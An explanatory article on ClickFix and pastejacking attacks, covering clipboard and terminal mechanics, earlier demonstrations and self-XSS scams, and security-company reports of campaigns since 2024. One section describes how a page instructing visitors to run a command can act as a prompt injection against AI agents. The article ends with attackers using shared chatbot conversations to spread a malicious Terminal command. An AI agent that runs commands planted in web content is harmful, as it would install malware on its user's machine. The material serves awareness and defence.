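# ClickFix and pastejacking: attacks that get people and AI agents to run copied commands

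## How pasted text becomes a running command

ClickFix and pastejacking are attacks that use copy and paste to run an attacker's command on someone else's computer. In a ClickFix attack, a web page or message gives the reader a reason to act, such as a fake error or a fake robot check, followed by steps that end with pasting and running a command. In pastejacking, a page replaces what the reader has copied, so the pasted text differs from the text on the screen. MITRE's *User Execution* (2025), an entry in the non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques, covers ClickFix under the name "malicious copy and paste" and lists it for Windows, macOS and Linux. The researcher Dylan Ayrey demonstrated pastejacking in 2016, and security companies began reporting ClickFix campaigns in 2024.

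Neither attack needs a bug, because the browser, the clipboard and the command line all work as intended. The lure is the page or message that gives the victim a reason to act, and the payload is the malicious program that the pasted command finally fetches and runs. In most of the campaigns the security company Group-IB has observed, the payload was an infostealer, which is malware that collects passwords, browser sessions, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker.

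### The clipboard, the shell and the Run dialog

The clipboard is the operating system's temporary store for copied text. According to Mozilla's overview, *Clipboard API*, most or all programs on the machine can access it, so text copied in a browser can be pasted into a word processor. A single copied item can be stored in several versions. *Clipboard API and events* (2026), a draft from the web standards consortium W3C, gives the example of a range of spreadsheet cells stored as an image, a table and plain text. The program that receives the paste picks the version it can use.

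A terminal is a window for running commands as text. Apple's *What is Terminal on Mac?* describes the Mac's version as an app for advanced users and developers, and many people own a computer for years without opening a terminal. A program called the shell reads each line entered in the window, identifies the command it names, and runs it.

A harmless example is `echo hello`, which only prints the word "hello". When a reader selects it on a web page and presses Ctrl+C, the browser copies its ten characters to the clipboard. The reader then opens a terminal and pastes them after the shell's prompt, but nothing runs until the reader presses Enter (Return on a Mac, as Apple's *Execute commands and run tools in Terminal on Mac* describes). The shell then takes the first word as the command and the second as its input, and "hello" appears on the next line.

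Those ten characters carry no record of who wrote them. By default, a terminal sends pasted text onward exactly as if the user had typed it, only faster, according to *Disabling bracketed paste mode*, a page in the manual for PuTTY, a terminal program for Windows. The command then runs with the logged-in user's permissions, so it can open any file that user can. Security software also has trouble monitoring this step. Wardle (2026), in *ClickFix*, looked into building a macOS detector on the events the system reports when a program starts. He found them insufficient because the shell runs many commands, such as `echo`, without starting a new program, so no such event occurs.

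Windows has a shorter route through the Run dialog, a small box that opens with Windows+R. According to Brink's *Enable or Disable Modern Run Dialog in Windows 11*, it accepts the name of a command, program, folder, document or internet resource. `echo hello` fails there because the dialog is not a shell and Windows has no separate program called echo. But `cmd /k echo hello` works, because it starts the Windows command interpreter and passes it the rest of the line. A lure written for the Run dialog uses the same structure, usually with PowerShell, a more powerful Windows shell, in place of `cmd`.

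Pasting into the Run dialog is ordinary. Microsoft measured how people used the old dialog before replacing it, and found that some paste text there and copy it straight out again to strip the formatting (*The new Run dialog*, 2026). *Attack Techniques*, a post on the Microsoft security engineer's blog text/plain, says that the location bars in File Explorer and the "open file" window also run what people enter, and that attackers have used the one in the "open file" window.

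### Why a newline can run the command by itself

In the `echo hello` example, the reader could look at the line between pasting it and pressing Enter. A line break at the end of the copied text can remove that chance. Terminals traditionally treated a pasted line break as a press of the Enter key, so `echo hello` followed by a line break ran as soon as it was pasted, and a block of ten lines ran as ten commands. A user reported this behavior in Launchpad's *Terminal should prompt for confirmation before pasting text containing newlines*, mainly out of concern about accidents, since people forget what they last copied. The behavior also helped pastejacking attackers, because the substituted command could finish before the victim had read it.

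The usual remedy is bracketed paste. The terminal puts one special marker before the pasted text and another after it, so the shell can tell a paste from typing. Modern versions of bash, a common Linux shell, highlight the pasted text and hold it until the user presses Return, even if it contains a line break. GNU (2022) documents the setting as on by default in Readline, the library that handles line editing for bash. *you cant paste enter into a linux terminal* (2023), a post on shkspr.mobi, gives a first-hand account of the effect on a user with no working keyboard. He assembled a command by copying single letters from a news story, but pasting a line break from the same page did not run it. He traced the behaviour to bash 5.1.

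Protection still depends on the combination of terminal and shell. GNOME's *Prevent Pastejacking*, a report to the developers of a Linux desktop, noted that the published demonstrations worked in bash but failed in zsh on the same terminal. PuTTY lets users turn bracketed paste off. Windows Terminal warns users when pasted text contains a line break, but text/plain observes that the warning helps only those who already suspect an attack. ClickFix needs no technical workaround for these protections because its lure tells the victim to press Enter.

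### When a web page may write to the clipboard

A page can change the clipboard in two ways. In the first, the reader selects text and presses Ctrl+C. Before copying the text, the browser notifies any script on the page that has registered for the copy event, and that script may cancel the normal copy and supply other text. The W3C draft includes sample code that puts "Hello, world!" on the clipboard whatever the reader selects. The feature has legitimate uses, such as copying a picture without the text around it. The draft acknowledges that scripts may use it to "annoy and confuse users", classes this as a nuisance, and leaves any further restriction to browser makers.

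The other way is for a script to pass a string to one of the browser's clipboard functions, which doesn't require the user to select any text. MDN's *Clipboard*, a page of Mozilla's reference for web developers, gives an example of a button that replaces the clipboard's contents with "<empty clipboard>". The "copy" buttons beside code samples work this way, and so does the "I'm not a robot" box in a ClickFix lure.

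Browsers set different limits on when a script may write to the clipboard. Fahleson (2025), in *The uncertain future of async clipboard integration*, compared three browsers for a remote-desktop project. Firefox 144 allowed a write within five seconds of a click or similar user action, and Safari 26 within one second. Chrome 142 required no click. The Chrome result seems to conflict with Stade (2022), a Chromium engineer, who wrote that the browser needs either a user action at the time of the write or an explicit grant of permission. Chrome probably required no click because it automatically grants the write permission to the page in the active tab, according to *Unblocking clipboard access*, a Google guide for developers on web.dev.

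For a ClickFix lure the disagreement hardly matters, because the victim clicks a button in the fake check anyway. In Group-IB's breakdown of the attack, the script fills the clipboard at that moment and the victim sees "nothing at all". The clipboard's contents aren't displayed, and browsers do not normally announce a write. Browser makers have generally guarded more closely against pages reading the clipboard than against pages changing it. Browsers prompt for reading because, as web.dev explains, people copy passwords and personal details that a page with free access could collect. The same guide warns that a page could silently place a destructive command on the clipboard, yet it describes a system in which the active page may write without asking.

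### The one-line installer

The payload is usually a program too large to fit in a short pasted line, so the line downloads it. The common form on macOS and Linux is `curl ADDRESS | sh`, where ADDRESS is a web address. `curl` downloads whatever is at that address. The vertical bar, called a pipe, passes the download to the next command instead of showing it on the screen. `sh` is a shell, which runs the downloaded text as a list of commands. The user sees only the pasted line, but the download may contain several hundred more, and whoever controls the address can change them at any time.

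Plenty of legitimate software installs this way. In a forum thread that fria opened in 2026, *macOS 26.4 Brings New Terminal Security Feature to Stop Malicious Commands*, one participant complained of seeing such lines from "software vendors who should know better". A forum comment is weak evidence of how common the practice is, but Group-IB, writing about attackers, says that command-line installation is normal for AI assistants and coding tools, so people looking for those tools see nothing odd in being told to paste something into a terminal. To detect attacks, MITRE advises looking for a download piped into a shell, together with a temporary file and an outgoing connection soon afterwards. A legitimate installer could easily produce the same sequence. It differs from an attack in what the address serves and who controls it, neither of which is visible in the pasted line.

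Attackers often make the line unreadable too. Base64, a common way of writing data in letters and digits, turns `echo hello` into `ZWNobyBoZWxsbw==`. Any computer can decode this, but a person who carefully reads the pasted text can't tell what the command does.

### Files carry a label and pasted text mostly does not

Operating systems have long applied extra checks to files from the internet, which requires a record of each file's origin, or provenance. On Windows that record is the Mark of the Web. *Mark of the Web* (Stevens, 2025) describes it as a small piece of data that the browser stores alongside a downloaded file, with a number for the zone of origin (3 means the internet) and often the source address. Microsoft Office opens a marked document in a restricted view, and SmartScreen, a Windows safety check, shows a prompt before a marked program starts. The mark generally survives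 copying to another disk of the same format, and many archive tools pass it on to the files they unpack.

The Mac has had a quarantine flag since 2007. If an app has the flag when it first runs, a set of checks called Gatekeeper looks for a registered developer's signature and Apple's own clearance of the app, according to MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*. The weakness is that the downloading app decides whether to attach the flag, so the Eclectic Light Company's *Quarantine and the quarantine flag* (2020) calls the system opt-in. Browsers attach it, but MITRE notes that `curl` may not.

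A pasted command therefore bypasses these checks. The text is not a file, so it cannot carry such a label. Whatever the command downloads may also arrive without one, or may pass straight into the shell without being saved as a file. Wardle adds that Gatekeeper regulates app launches, so it does not cover a command typed into a terminal that is already open.

The clipboard can also hold the source of copied text. The blog *text/plain* describes how Chromium and Firefox store the source page's address as a separate item alongside the text, and how Internet Explorer did something similar from 2011. A program that receives the paste could look up that address and warn the user, but a shell that takes only the plain text never gets it. According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the Mac can now warn people who seldom use Terminal when they paste a command copied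 from a website, a chat agent or an email app.

### Substitution and persuasion

These attacks use two different deceptions, and evidence about one may reveal very little about the other. In substitution, the pasted text differs from the text the reader saw. The reader may correctly judge that `echo hello` is safe to run, but the page has put a different command on the clipboard. Pasting into a plain text editor first and reading the result will usually expose the swap.

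When an attack relies on persuasion, the reader misunderstands why they are running the command or what it does. The pasted text can be exactly what the page displayed, so rereading it helps only people who can tell what the command would do, and most people fooled by a fake robot check cannot. Bracketed paste doesn't protect them either, because they press Enter on purpose.

The familiar ClickFix page uses both substitution and persuasion. In the fake robot check that Group-IB examined, clicking the box copied a command that the victim had neither selected nor read. A pop-up then explained how to open the Run dialog and paste it. The hidden copy is the simplest form of substitution, and the instructions are persuasion. Without the instructions, the command would have stayed on the clipboard until the victim next copied something.

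### Agents and prompt injection

AI agents can also copy commands from web pages. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a desktop or a shell. When asked to install a program, it may open the project's page, find the installation command and run it. An agent with direct access to a shell does not need the clipboard, because it can write out the command it has just read. An agent that works a desktop by mouse and keyboard may click a copy button and paste, and a page that swaps the copied text for another command can then trick it as it would a person. Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads that the agent follows as if its user had given the instruction. A sentence telling visitors to run a command before continuing can therefore be a ClickFix lure for a person and a prompt injection for an agent.

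An agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds, because users often want it to follow a page of installation steps, just as people follow such pages themselves. This raises the questions of what we can learn from the success of these attacks about running instructions found in content, and whether an agent that runs copied commands is easier to fool than a person.

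## Earlier demonstrations and scams with copied text

Years before ClickFix, security researchers showed that a web page could replace the command a reader copied from it with a different one. Scammers were also persuading Facebook users to paste code they could not understand.

### Text hidden inside the selection

Jann Horn's test page shows what looks like an ordinary command for downloading a programming project. A visitor who pastes it into a terminal sees a greeting by username, a warning about copying code from untrusted websites, and the first line of the file that lists the computer's user accounts. Naked Security's *Why you can’t trust things you copy and paste from web pages* explains that the page's text contains extra commands in the middle of the visible one, hidden by a styling rule that places them 100 pixels above and to the left of the page.

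This works because the browser copies the text between the two ends of the selection in the page's source, even if some of it is off the screen. Suppose a page displays `echo good morning`, but its source has `evening; echo good` hidden between "good" and "morning". A reader who selects the line and copies it gets `echo good evening; echo good morning`. The semicolon separates two commands, so the shell prints two lines instead of the one the reader expected.

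The trick is older than Horn's page. *User iteraction based exploitation*, a 2008 article on the hacking site ush.it, describes it as discovered two years earlier. Its writers carried more than 100 kilobytes of hidden text in a single copy, far more than an attacker would need.

The trick uses only styling, so turning off JavaScript does not prevent it. It worked in Chrome, Firefox and Safari, according to Malwarebytes' *Clipboard poisoning attacks on the Mac* (2016). It works only if the reader's selection includes the hidden text, so someone who copies just the first two words of the example gets exactly what they saw.

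### Replacing the text after the copy

Dylan Ayrey's 2016 demonstration, which gave pastejacking its name, used a script instead. His page invites visitors to copy `echo "not evil"`. The script waits for a "keydown" event, which the browser sends whenever someone presses a key, so pressing Ctrl+C triggers it. The browser copies the selected text as usual, but 0.8 seconds later the script calls the browser function `execCommand('copy')` to replace that text on the clipboard with its own.

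The visitor then pastes `echo "evil"` followed by a newline. Because of the newline, a terminal without paste protection prints "evil" before the visitor can read the command. Thomas Reed of Malwarebytes tried this on a Mac, and the command ran without his pressing Return.

Ayrey told SecurityWeek, for *Pastejacking Attack Allows Hackers to Execute Malicious Code*, that scripts extended the older trick by letting a page change the clipboard after an event, or on a short timer following one. The delay lets the ordinary copy finish first, and most people probably take longer than 0.8 seconds to switch to a terminal and paste. It also no longer matters which text the visitor selects, because the script replaces anything they use the keyboard to copy from the page.

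Scripts also made it easier to put control characters on the clipboard. These are codes for keys such as Escape, which a program may act on instead of displaying. They can be used to attack vim, a text editor that runs inside a terminal. Vim has one mode for typing text and another in which each key is a command. A pasted Escape character can switch vim from the first mode to the second, and vim then treats the rest of the paste as commands, including ones that start other programs. A user who pastes a command into vim to inspect it could therefore trigger the attack. Naked Security recommends inspecting it in Notepad or TextEdit, since neither can run commands.

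An attacker can also hide what the copied commands did. One of Ayrey's examples creates a file in the user's home folder, clears the terminal and then displays the command the user meant to copy. Reed built a similar sequence that unpacked and ran a small test file. The only signs were a "barely visible flicker" and the cleared window, which a newcomer to Terminal might think was normal.

The demonstration had limits. It missed people who copied with the right-click menu, it failed in Safari, and turning off JavaScript stopped it.

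### Bracketed paste and paste warnings

Bracketed paste, which marks the start and end of pasted text for the shell, was already available as a defence. Horn's page has a second test box that tries to bypass it by including a copy of the end marker in the hidden text. If the terminal passes the copy along, the shell ends the paste there and treats the remaining text as typing. A terminal can block this attack by removing any markers from the pasted text before adding its own.

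Many terminals did not do so in 2018. Beaupré (2018), in *A look at terminal emulators, part 1*, compared ten Linux terminals, and his test notes, *terms benchmarks*, record how each handled Horn's page. With bracketed paste off, all ten ran the hidden commands. With it on, all ten stopped the commands from the first box, but only GNOME Terminal, Terminator, Xfce Terminal and xterm stopped those from the second. Bash users also had to turn on bracketed paste themselves at the time, and Beaupré thought it was especially likely to be missing on remote servers, where fewer people configure their shell carefully.

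Support for bracketed paste has since become much more common. terminfo-dev's *DECSET 2004 bracketed paste* (2026) found it in 11 of 12 terminals, and most modern shells now turn it on by default. But the test only checks whether a terminal can enter the mode, so a terminal could pass and still let a forged end marker through.

Some terminals warn the user instead. In 2016 iTerm, a replacement for the Mac's Terminal, and Cmder, a Windows program, both showed a warning before pasting a command with a newline. Reed's sequence got past iTerm because the program looked for a newline at the end of the text, and his had none there. Every command except the last ran, and the last, which was the one the user wanted, waited for the user to press Return.

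Beaupré preferred a plugin for the terminal urxvt that asks for confirmation before any paste containing a newline. It passed both of Horn's tests even with bracketed paste off. A reader then replied with a paste that needed no newline, because bash also runs a line when it receives a certain control character. Beaupré tried a version of it, and it seemed to bypass the plugin. Another reader changed his copy of the plugin to strip out one troublesome character, and the first reader replied with two more examples that used other characters. Windows Terminal's warning also checks for line breaks, so it doesn't appear for a one-line ClickFix command with no line break at the end.

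### The Flash adverts of 2008

Scammers were overwriting clipboards eight years before Ayrey's demonstration, through Flash, an Adobe browser plug-in that many websites used for animated adverts. In August 2008 SC Magazine reported that rogue Flash adverts on legitimate sites were putting a link to a fake antivirus product on visitors' clipboards. ITPro's *Adobe investigates clipboard Flash attacks* named Newsweek and Digg among the sites reportedly affected, and reported victims on Mac, Windows and Linux.

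The advert repeatedly called a Flash function that sets the clipboard's contents, so the link soon replaced anything else the visitor copied. Victims had to close the program responsible or restart the computer to get their clipboard back. MITRE's *CVE-2008-3873* (2008), an entry in the public register of software flaws, confirms that attackers used the method that August and that it needed no action from the user.

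These scammers actually used substitution, but they inserted a link instead of a command. Pasting the link ran nothing, so they still needed someone to open it and pay for the product.

Adobe released its fix in October with Flash Player 10. McCauley (2008) told developers in *Understanding the security changes in Flash Player 10* that an advert could now set the clipboard only in response to a mouse click or key press. That ended the constant overwriting, but a developer who welcomed the change had pointed out in September, in *Thanx for not killing the Flash clipboard* (2008), that an attacker could still lead someone to click on a malicious Flash movie, or give the movie the keyboard focus and wait for any key. Ayrey's script waited for a key press in much the same way.

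### Self-XSS in the address bar

Self-XSS is a closer ancestor of ClickFix because the victim deliberately pastes and runs the code. The name comes from cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a script to run inside another site's page, normally by exploiting a flaw in the site. In self-XSS, the attacker only has to persuade the victim to run the script there.

Browsers used to run JavaScript entered in the address bar. For example, `javascript:alert("hello")` opened a small box containing "hello". Such scripts ran as part of the open page, with the same access as the page's own scripts. On Facebook, they could send invitations or post messages as the logged-in user.

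Scammers promised gifts, secrets and videos. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer group that tracks attacks, described a Facebook page offering "The Truth" about text messaging. Visitors who became fans of the page saw a block of scrambled JavaScript and a request to paste it into the address bar. CIO magazine described a scam that offered a free $25 Starbucks card and another, from May 2011, that promised a video of Osama bin Laden's death.

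Hutchison (2010), in *Please disallow "javascript:" URLs in browser address bars*, told a web standards mailing list about a lure that closely resembles a ClickFix page. The page, called "World's Hardest Riddle", selected text for its visitors and told them to press Ctrl-C, Alt-D, Ctrl-V and Enter to see the riddle. Few people knew that Alt-D moves the cursor to the address bar, and Hutchison expected most to think the keys were a magic sequence that unlocked the riddle. A ClickFix page that tells people to press Windows+R, Ctrl+V and Enter also hides a dangerous step among familiar keys.

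In November 2011 the method filled many Facebook users' newsfeeds with pornography and violent images. Facebook said people had pasted malicious script into the address bar and unknowingly shared the images (McConnachie, 2011, *Facebook under spam attack*). A Facebook engineer's review of the year, *My first year fighting spam*, lists self-XSS among the new attacks of 2011, but it had appeared earlier. In *Abusing Browser Address Bar for Fun and Profit*, Cao, Yang and colleagues searched 187 million Facebook wall posts from January 2008 to June 2009 and found 58 distinct address-bar scripts. They classed three-quarters as malicious, and most of these sent people to spam or malicious websites.

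Browser makers responded by removing the `javascript:` prefix from text pasted into the address bar, so anyone who wanted to run a script had to type the prefix. According to Lawrence's *Socially-Engineered XSS Attacks*, Internet Explorer also removed misspelled versions that it might otherwise have corrected. Facebook's engineer thought the company had blocked self-XSS well enough to push attackers towards fake video plug-ins, which required victims to do more.

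### The move to the developer console

The scam returned through the developer console, a panel in the browser where programmers test scripts on the open page. In *Prevent "Self-XSS" attacks that involve developer tools*, a report to the makers of Firefox, jruderman admitted to having been too optimistic about the earlier fix. Security Affairs' *Facebook scammers exploit your intention to hack friends’ account* cited an estimate by Narang, a researcher at the security company Symantec, that the scam had raised the "like" counts of some pages by 50,000 to 100,000. Likes are a poor measure of the number of victims, since one account can like several pages.

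Scammers now lured people with a chance to break into someone else's account. *Facebook Self-XSS Scam Fools Users into Hacking Themselves* (The Hacker News, 2014) describes a version in which people went to the target's profile, opened the console from the right-click menu, pasted the code and pressed Enter. They knew they were running code and expected it to do harm, but they were wrong about whose account it would harm.

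Facebook put a warning in the browser's JavaScript console. Lifehacker described it as showing "Stop!" in giant letters, which were red in Chrome. According to *Facebook JavaScript Console Warning* (2014), Facebook added below this that if someone had told the user to paste something there, "it is a scam and will give them access to your Facebook account". Facebook also disabled the console in Chrome for a time, and people who wanted it back had to choose a setting labelled "Allow my account to be hijacked if I paste malicious JavaScript".

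Chrome and Firefox later built the protection into the browser. In Chrome's version, described in Google's *What are self-XSS attacks?*, the console blocks a paste from an inexperienced user and shows a warning, and the user must type "allow pasting" to continue. Chrome counts a user as experienced once their profile has at least five commands in its console history, and it doesn't show the warning again after someone has overridden it. A scammer can add "type allow pasting" to the instructions, just as earlier scammers could ask people to type the missing prefix. Google argues that the extra step makes people more likely to read the warning. It gives no figures, and invites sites with their own warnings to help measure the effect.

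### How many people pasted the script

Cao and colleagues made a rare attempt to count victims. In April 2013 they found 5,312 copies of one lure on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. The lure presented a script as a way to check whether the reader's computer contained pornography, but the script posted a string of replies in the reader's name, which raised the ranking of whoever had started the thread.

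They estimate that over 70,000 people were fooled, but do not show the calculation. An average of 150 replies on each of 5,312 posts makes about 797,000 replies. The script they print adds eleven replies each time it runs, which gives roughly 72,000 people, but only if nearly every reply came from the script and hardly anyone ran it twice. In their conclusion, they give a lower figure, more than 40,000, without explaining the difference.

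They also ran a survey and an experiment. For the survey, they paid people online to read messages that supposedly came from a close friend and say whether they would paste the code. Across the 823 usable responses, about 40% said yes on average. The rate was highest for family news such as a wedding photo, at 52.7%, compared with 29.2% for free tickets. When respondents had to type the `javascript:` prefix themselves, 20.3% were willing, compared with 38.2% when they could paste everything.

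In March 2012, the researchers used a fake Facebook account to offer its 123 friends a wedding animation, in the form of a harmless script that reported back to the researchers' server. Six people ran it within a day, or 4.9% of the friends. The rate among those who saw the post was probably higher, but nobody knows how many did. A real friend's post might also have done better than a stranger's. Even so, the survey answers look like a poor guide to what people do when they see a lure among other posts.

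In the survey, people who said they had programming experience were the most willing to paste the code, at 53.1%, compared with 33.9% of those with none and 27.6% of those who had programmed only a few times. Some respondents explained in their comments what the program did but missed the malicious part. Chrome exempts experienced users on Google's assumption that developers usually look over code before running it and that non-developers face a much higher risk. The survey suggests that looking over code may give some people false confidence, though respondents rated their own experience and most were not deciding about a real command.

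### Pasted commands in real use before 2024

By 2018, scammers were getting people to run copied text in the terminal instead of the browser. Verhoef (2018), in *Crypto community target of MacOS malware*, reported that people posing as administrators in cryptocurrency chat groups on Slack and Discord were sharing short commands for Mac users to run. Each command downloaded and started a malicious program. None of the 60 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, detected the program. According to Intego, a Mac security company, the scammers claimed the command would make sure that a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) was open so that a transaction could finish. As in ClickFix, victims ran a command to fix a fake problem, but they were told about the problem in a message instead of on a web page.

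There is no comparable record of attacks using pastejacking in Ayrey's sense. Reed knew of none when he wrote in May 2016, and there appears to be no public report of a real attack before 2024 in which a page secretly swapped a copied terminal command. This is weak evidence that none happened, because a victim who noticed only a flicker would have had little to report.

Some later reports use the word "pastejacking" for attacks that also depended on persuasion, so they are not evidence that Ayrey's version had spread. Truesec, a security company, called paste-jacking relatively new in an undated alert about a campaign that installed the infostealer Lumma, and advised customers to disable the Run dialog. Palo Alto Networks' *Detection of Pastejacking Social Engineering Tactics* uses the term for the step in ClickFix where a click on a fake verification check fills the clipboard.

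Horn's and Ayrey's pages showed that the swap was possible in ordinary browsers and that a careful look at the page could not reveal it. They could not show how often it would succeed, because most visitors presumably came to see the trick work, and someone who expects a swap behaves differently from someone installing a program in a hurry. The ush.it writers tried their version on security-minded friends and reported good success, but they gave no numbers.

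## Case reports of ClickFix campaigns since 2024

The public record of large campaigns that rely on pasted commands begins in March 2024. Most of it comes from security companies that intercepted the emails, visited the hacked websites or cleaned up customers' computers.

### The first campaigns

On 1 March 2024 a criminal group sent more than 100,000 emails to thousands of organisations around the world. The email security company Proofpoint, in *From Clipboard to Compromise*, attributes the campaign to TA571, its label for a group that spreads malware for other criminals. Each email had an attached web page that looked like a Microsoft Word document with an error message. According to the message, the "Word Online" extension was missing. The reader could click "How to fix" or "Auto-fix".

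Clicking "How to fix" copied a Base64-encoded PowerShell command and displayed instructions to open a PowerShell window and right-click inside it. This pasted and ran the command immediately, so the victim had no chance to read it. Clicking "Auto-fix" opened a Windows Explorer window showing a file named "fix" on a remote server, which the victim had to open. Depending on the version, the attack installed Matanbuchus, which downloads other malware, or DarkGate, which gives an attacker remote control. Proofpoint also judges that TA571's infections can lead to ransomware.

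In early April, Proofpoint saw the same trick in ClearFake, a series of attacks that add malicious code to legitimate websites. In a ClearFake lure from May, a visitor to a hacked site saw the normal page, then a warning on top of it claiming that the site would not display correctly without a new "root certificate". Browsers use root certificates to decide which sites to trust, so the request sounded technical but plausible. A button copied a script, and the instructions explained how to open PowerShell and paste it.

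The script emptied the clipboard, displayed a decoy message and downloaded a second script, which fetched a third. The third looked for signs that it was running on a virtual machine, which researchers often use to study malware, and stopped if it found them. Otherwise, a fourth script downloaded an archive containing legitimate programs and a malicious library file. When one of the programs started, it loaded the library, which launched the infostealer Lumma.

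Lumma then downloaded a cryptocurrency miner, a tool for installing more malware, and a program that replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the clipboard with the attacker's own. This last program changed the clipboard as a pastejacking page does, but could do so on any website the victim used. Proofpoint found that the one pasted script could lead to five kinds of malware. Its analysis describes what they were built to steal but doesn't give losses for any particular victim.

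TA571 kept adjusting its lure through the spring. It removed the wording about copying and pasting, because victims did not need to know that the button had filled their clipboard. It also alternated between the PowerShell window and the Run dialog. Proofpoint noted that PowerShell takes more steps to open, but a single right-click then runs the command before the victim reads it. The Run dialog is quicker, but the victim sees the code and may cancel.

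Sources date ClickFix differently, partly because the name changed its meaning. Proofpoint first used it for one group of hacked websites, found in mid-April 2024, that showed visitors a fake error asking them to repair a faulty browser update. In *Security Brief*, published in November 2024, Proofpoint extended the name to the whole technique. The browser security company Guardio, in *CAPTCHAgeddon*, dates the name to that later post and describes ClickFix as a successor to ClearFake, but Proofpoint recorded ClearFake using pasted commands from April. The technique may predate March 2024, when Proofpoint first saw it, and the 2018 scam in cryptocurrency chat groups had already used much the same persuasion.

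### From error messages to robot checks

In August 2024 attackers began putting fake CAPTCHA checks on websites related to video streaming. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to keep automated programs out, often just a box labelled "I'm not a robot". In mid-September the security researcher John Hammond released a free toolkit that demonstrated the fake version, and Proofpoint found attackers using the toolkit in emails within days. Going by Proofpoint's dates, Hammond was demonstrating something attackers already did, although his toolkit then made it easier for others to copy. Guardio, however, says the technique started as a "red-team trick", meaning one that security staff use to test their own defences.

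A campaign on 18 September used the toolkit against software developers. The attackers posted comments on GitHub, whose notification system emailed them to the people running each project. The comments were disguised as security warnings and linked to a fake GitHub page, where a robot check led victims to install Lumma. The copied command ended with a fake reCAPTCHA message, which was the only part victims could see in the Run dialog's small box. This hid the code that might have made them suspicious, a drawback Proofpoint had noticed in the spring.

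A robot check has several advantages over an error message as a lure. An error message works only if readers believe that something is broken and that they should fix it themselves. Some will call the IT department or go to another site instead. People already expect to follow a robot check's instructions and rarely know how a real one works, so pressing Windows+R may seem no different from clicking on pictures of traffic lights. The check also blocks the page they came for.

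Guardio describes attackers placing the checks where people would expect them, such as before a download or on a first visit to a site. One group copied news articles, blurred the text and asked readers to verify themselves before reading on. Others added video tutorials, or automatically inserted the logo of the site that had displayed their advert. The wording also changed, from a plain request to verify to a warning that the visitor's IP address looked suspicious. Guardio says these warnings made more people comply, but gives no rates.

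The fake check also displaced an older scam in which web pages offered malware disguised as a browser update. Guardio reports that fake checks first spread through adverts on streaming and free-software sites, then moved onto the hacked WordPress sites that had carried the fake updates. By late 2024, they had replaced most of the update prompts.

Some of the change must have been attackers switching methods, although the comparison suggests a contest between rivals. Proofpoint found pasted commands in every ClearFake campaign it saw after early April 2024, so the best-known users of fake updates had moved to pasting months before the fake checks appeared. Guardio says attackers switched because the checks were easier to set up, harder to detect and more convincing. Not needing a downloaded file would help attackers even if the two lures fooled equal numbers of people.

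Because so many groups have adopted the technique, Proofpoint concludes that it is probably very effective. That inference is reasonable for criminals who need to make money, but they could also have adopted the lure because it is inexpensive to use, not because it is persuasive.

### State-backed groups try it

Between October 2024 and early 2025, groups linked to North Korea, Iran and Russia also tricked targets into pasting and running commands. Proofpoint's *Around the World in 90 Days* describes four of these groups, each of which replaced one stage of an existing operation with this technique.

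The North Korean group TA427, which overlaps with a group other researchers call Kimsuky, put the most work into its lure. In January and February 2025, it approached people at fewer than five think tanks. In one case, its operators posed as a Japanese diplomat and asked the target to meet Japan's ambassador in Washington. The first email had a harmless attachment. After the target replied, the operators sent a PDF with a link to a "secure drive", where the target had to register before downloading a questionnaire.

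To register, the target had to copy a code into a terminal. The code was a PowerShell command followed by letters and numbers that looked like a real registration code. After running it, the target received a questionnaire about nuclear policy in Northeast Asia. In a January version of the attack, the command eventually installed QuasarRAT, a publicly available program for controlling a computer remotely.

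On 13 and 14 November 2024, the Iranian group TA450 sent a fake Microsoft security notice to at least 39 organisations, mostly in the Middle East. The email contained a command and instructions to open PowerShell as an administrator and paste it in. The command installed Level, a legitimate tool that IT departments use to manage computers remotely.

A suspected Russian group, which Proofpoint calls UNK_RemoteRogue, sent ten messages in December to people at two organisations connected with an arms manufacturer. Its fake Word page linked to a YouTube tutorial on running PowerShell. In October, Ukraine's computer emergency team had reported that the Russian group TA422, also called APT28, used a fake Google spreadsheet and a robot check.

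TA427 and TA450 both had their targets copy a visible command by hand. Proofpoint had suggested in its *Security Brief* that such lures probably work less well, because people may hesitate over a command they can see. A long, friendly exchange with someone posing as a diplomat might overcome that hesitation.

Most of these groups used ClickFix once and returned to their usual attacks. Proofpoint first suggested that they were only trying it out or that it had worked badly. TA427 used a slightly different version in April 2025, which suggests that it had not worked badly for that group but is little evidence about the others. Proofpoint saw no Chinese group using ClickFix, and thinks this is probably because of limits in what it can observe.

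### Hotels, Macs and ready-made kits

Criminal groups also tailored their lures to specific targets. Proofpoint found versions that imitated software used by transport and logistics companies, and a German-language one that posed as the Swiss online marketplace Ricardo. Guardio describes emails that appeared to come from Booking.com support and told property owners about account problems or urgent customer requests. The link opened a Booking.com login page that, without asking for a password, quickly changed to a robot check with the same branding. The attackers gave up a chance to steal one password because an infostealer could take all the passwords saved on the computer.

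By mid-2025, fake verification checks also offered commands for macOS and Linux. Mac users were told to open Terminal and run the command there. Guardio argues that people who have never seen a command line have no reason to find this request strange, because they don't know what normal use looks like.

Ready-made kits let attackers create ClickFix pages without building them from scratch. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found one called the IUAM ClickFix Generator on an exposed server, where it was active from July to early October 2025. The attacker filled in a web form with the page's title and messages, the instructions for the victim and the command to copy. The kit could detect the visitor's operating system and choose a matching command. It could also ask people on phones to switch to a desktop computer, where they could run the command.

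Unit 42 confirmed that attackers had used a page from this kit to install the infostealer DeerStealer on Windows. It also found a group of closely related pages that delivered Odyssey, an infostealer for Macs. Odyssey's operator rents it to other criminals and has offered in forum posts to supply lure pages on request. The other pages Unit 42 found differed enough in their code to suggest that several competing kits existed.

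The Odyssey pages are a documented case of criminals using Ayrey's clipboard substitution. The pages displayed a harmless-looking line of text beside a "Copy" button that put a different command on the clipboard, but they still relied on instructions to persuade visitors to run it.

### Lures with a genuine reason to paste

From late 2025, several campaigns reached people who already had a reason to run a command, so the attackers didn't need to invent one with a fake error or robot check.

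Attackers have used AI products as bait since at least October 2024, when Proofpoint saw adverts promising to "Unlock the Power of ChatGPT" that led to a fake check. In December 2025, attackers used the chatbots' own websites. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* traces one infection to a Mac user who searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two conversations appeared near the top of the results, one with ChatGPT and one with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Both services let users publish a conversation as a web page, and both pages gave instructions that included a Terminal command for "safe system cleanup".

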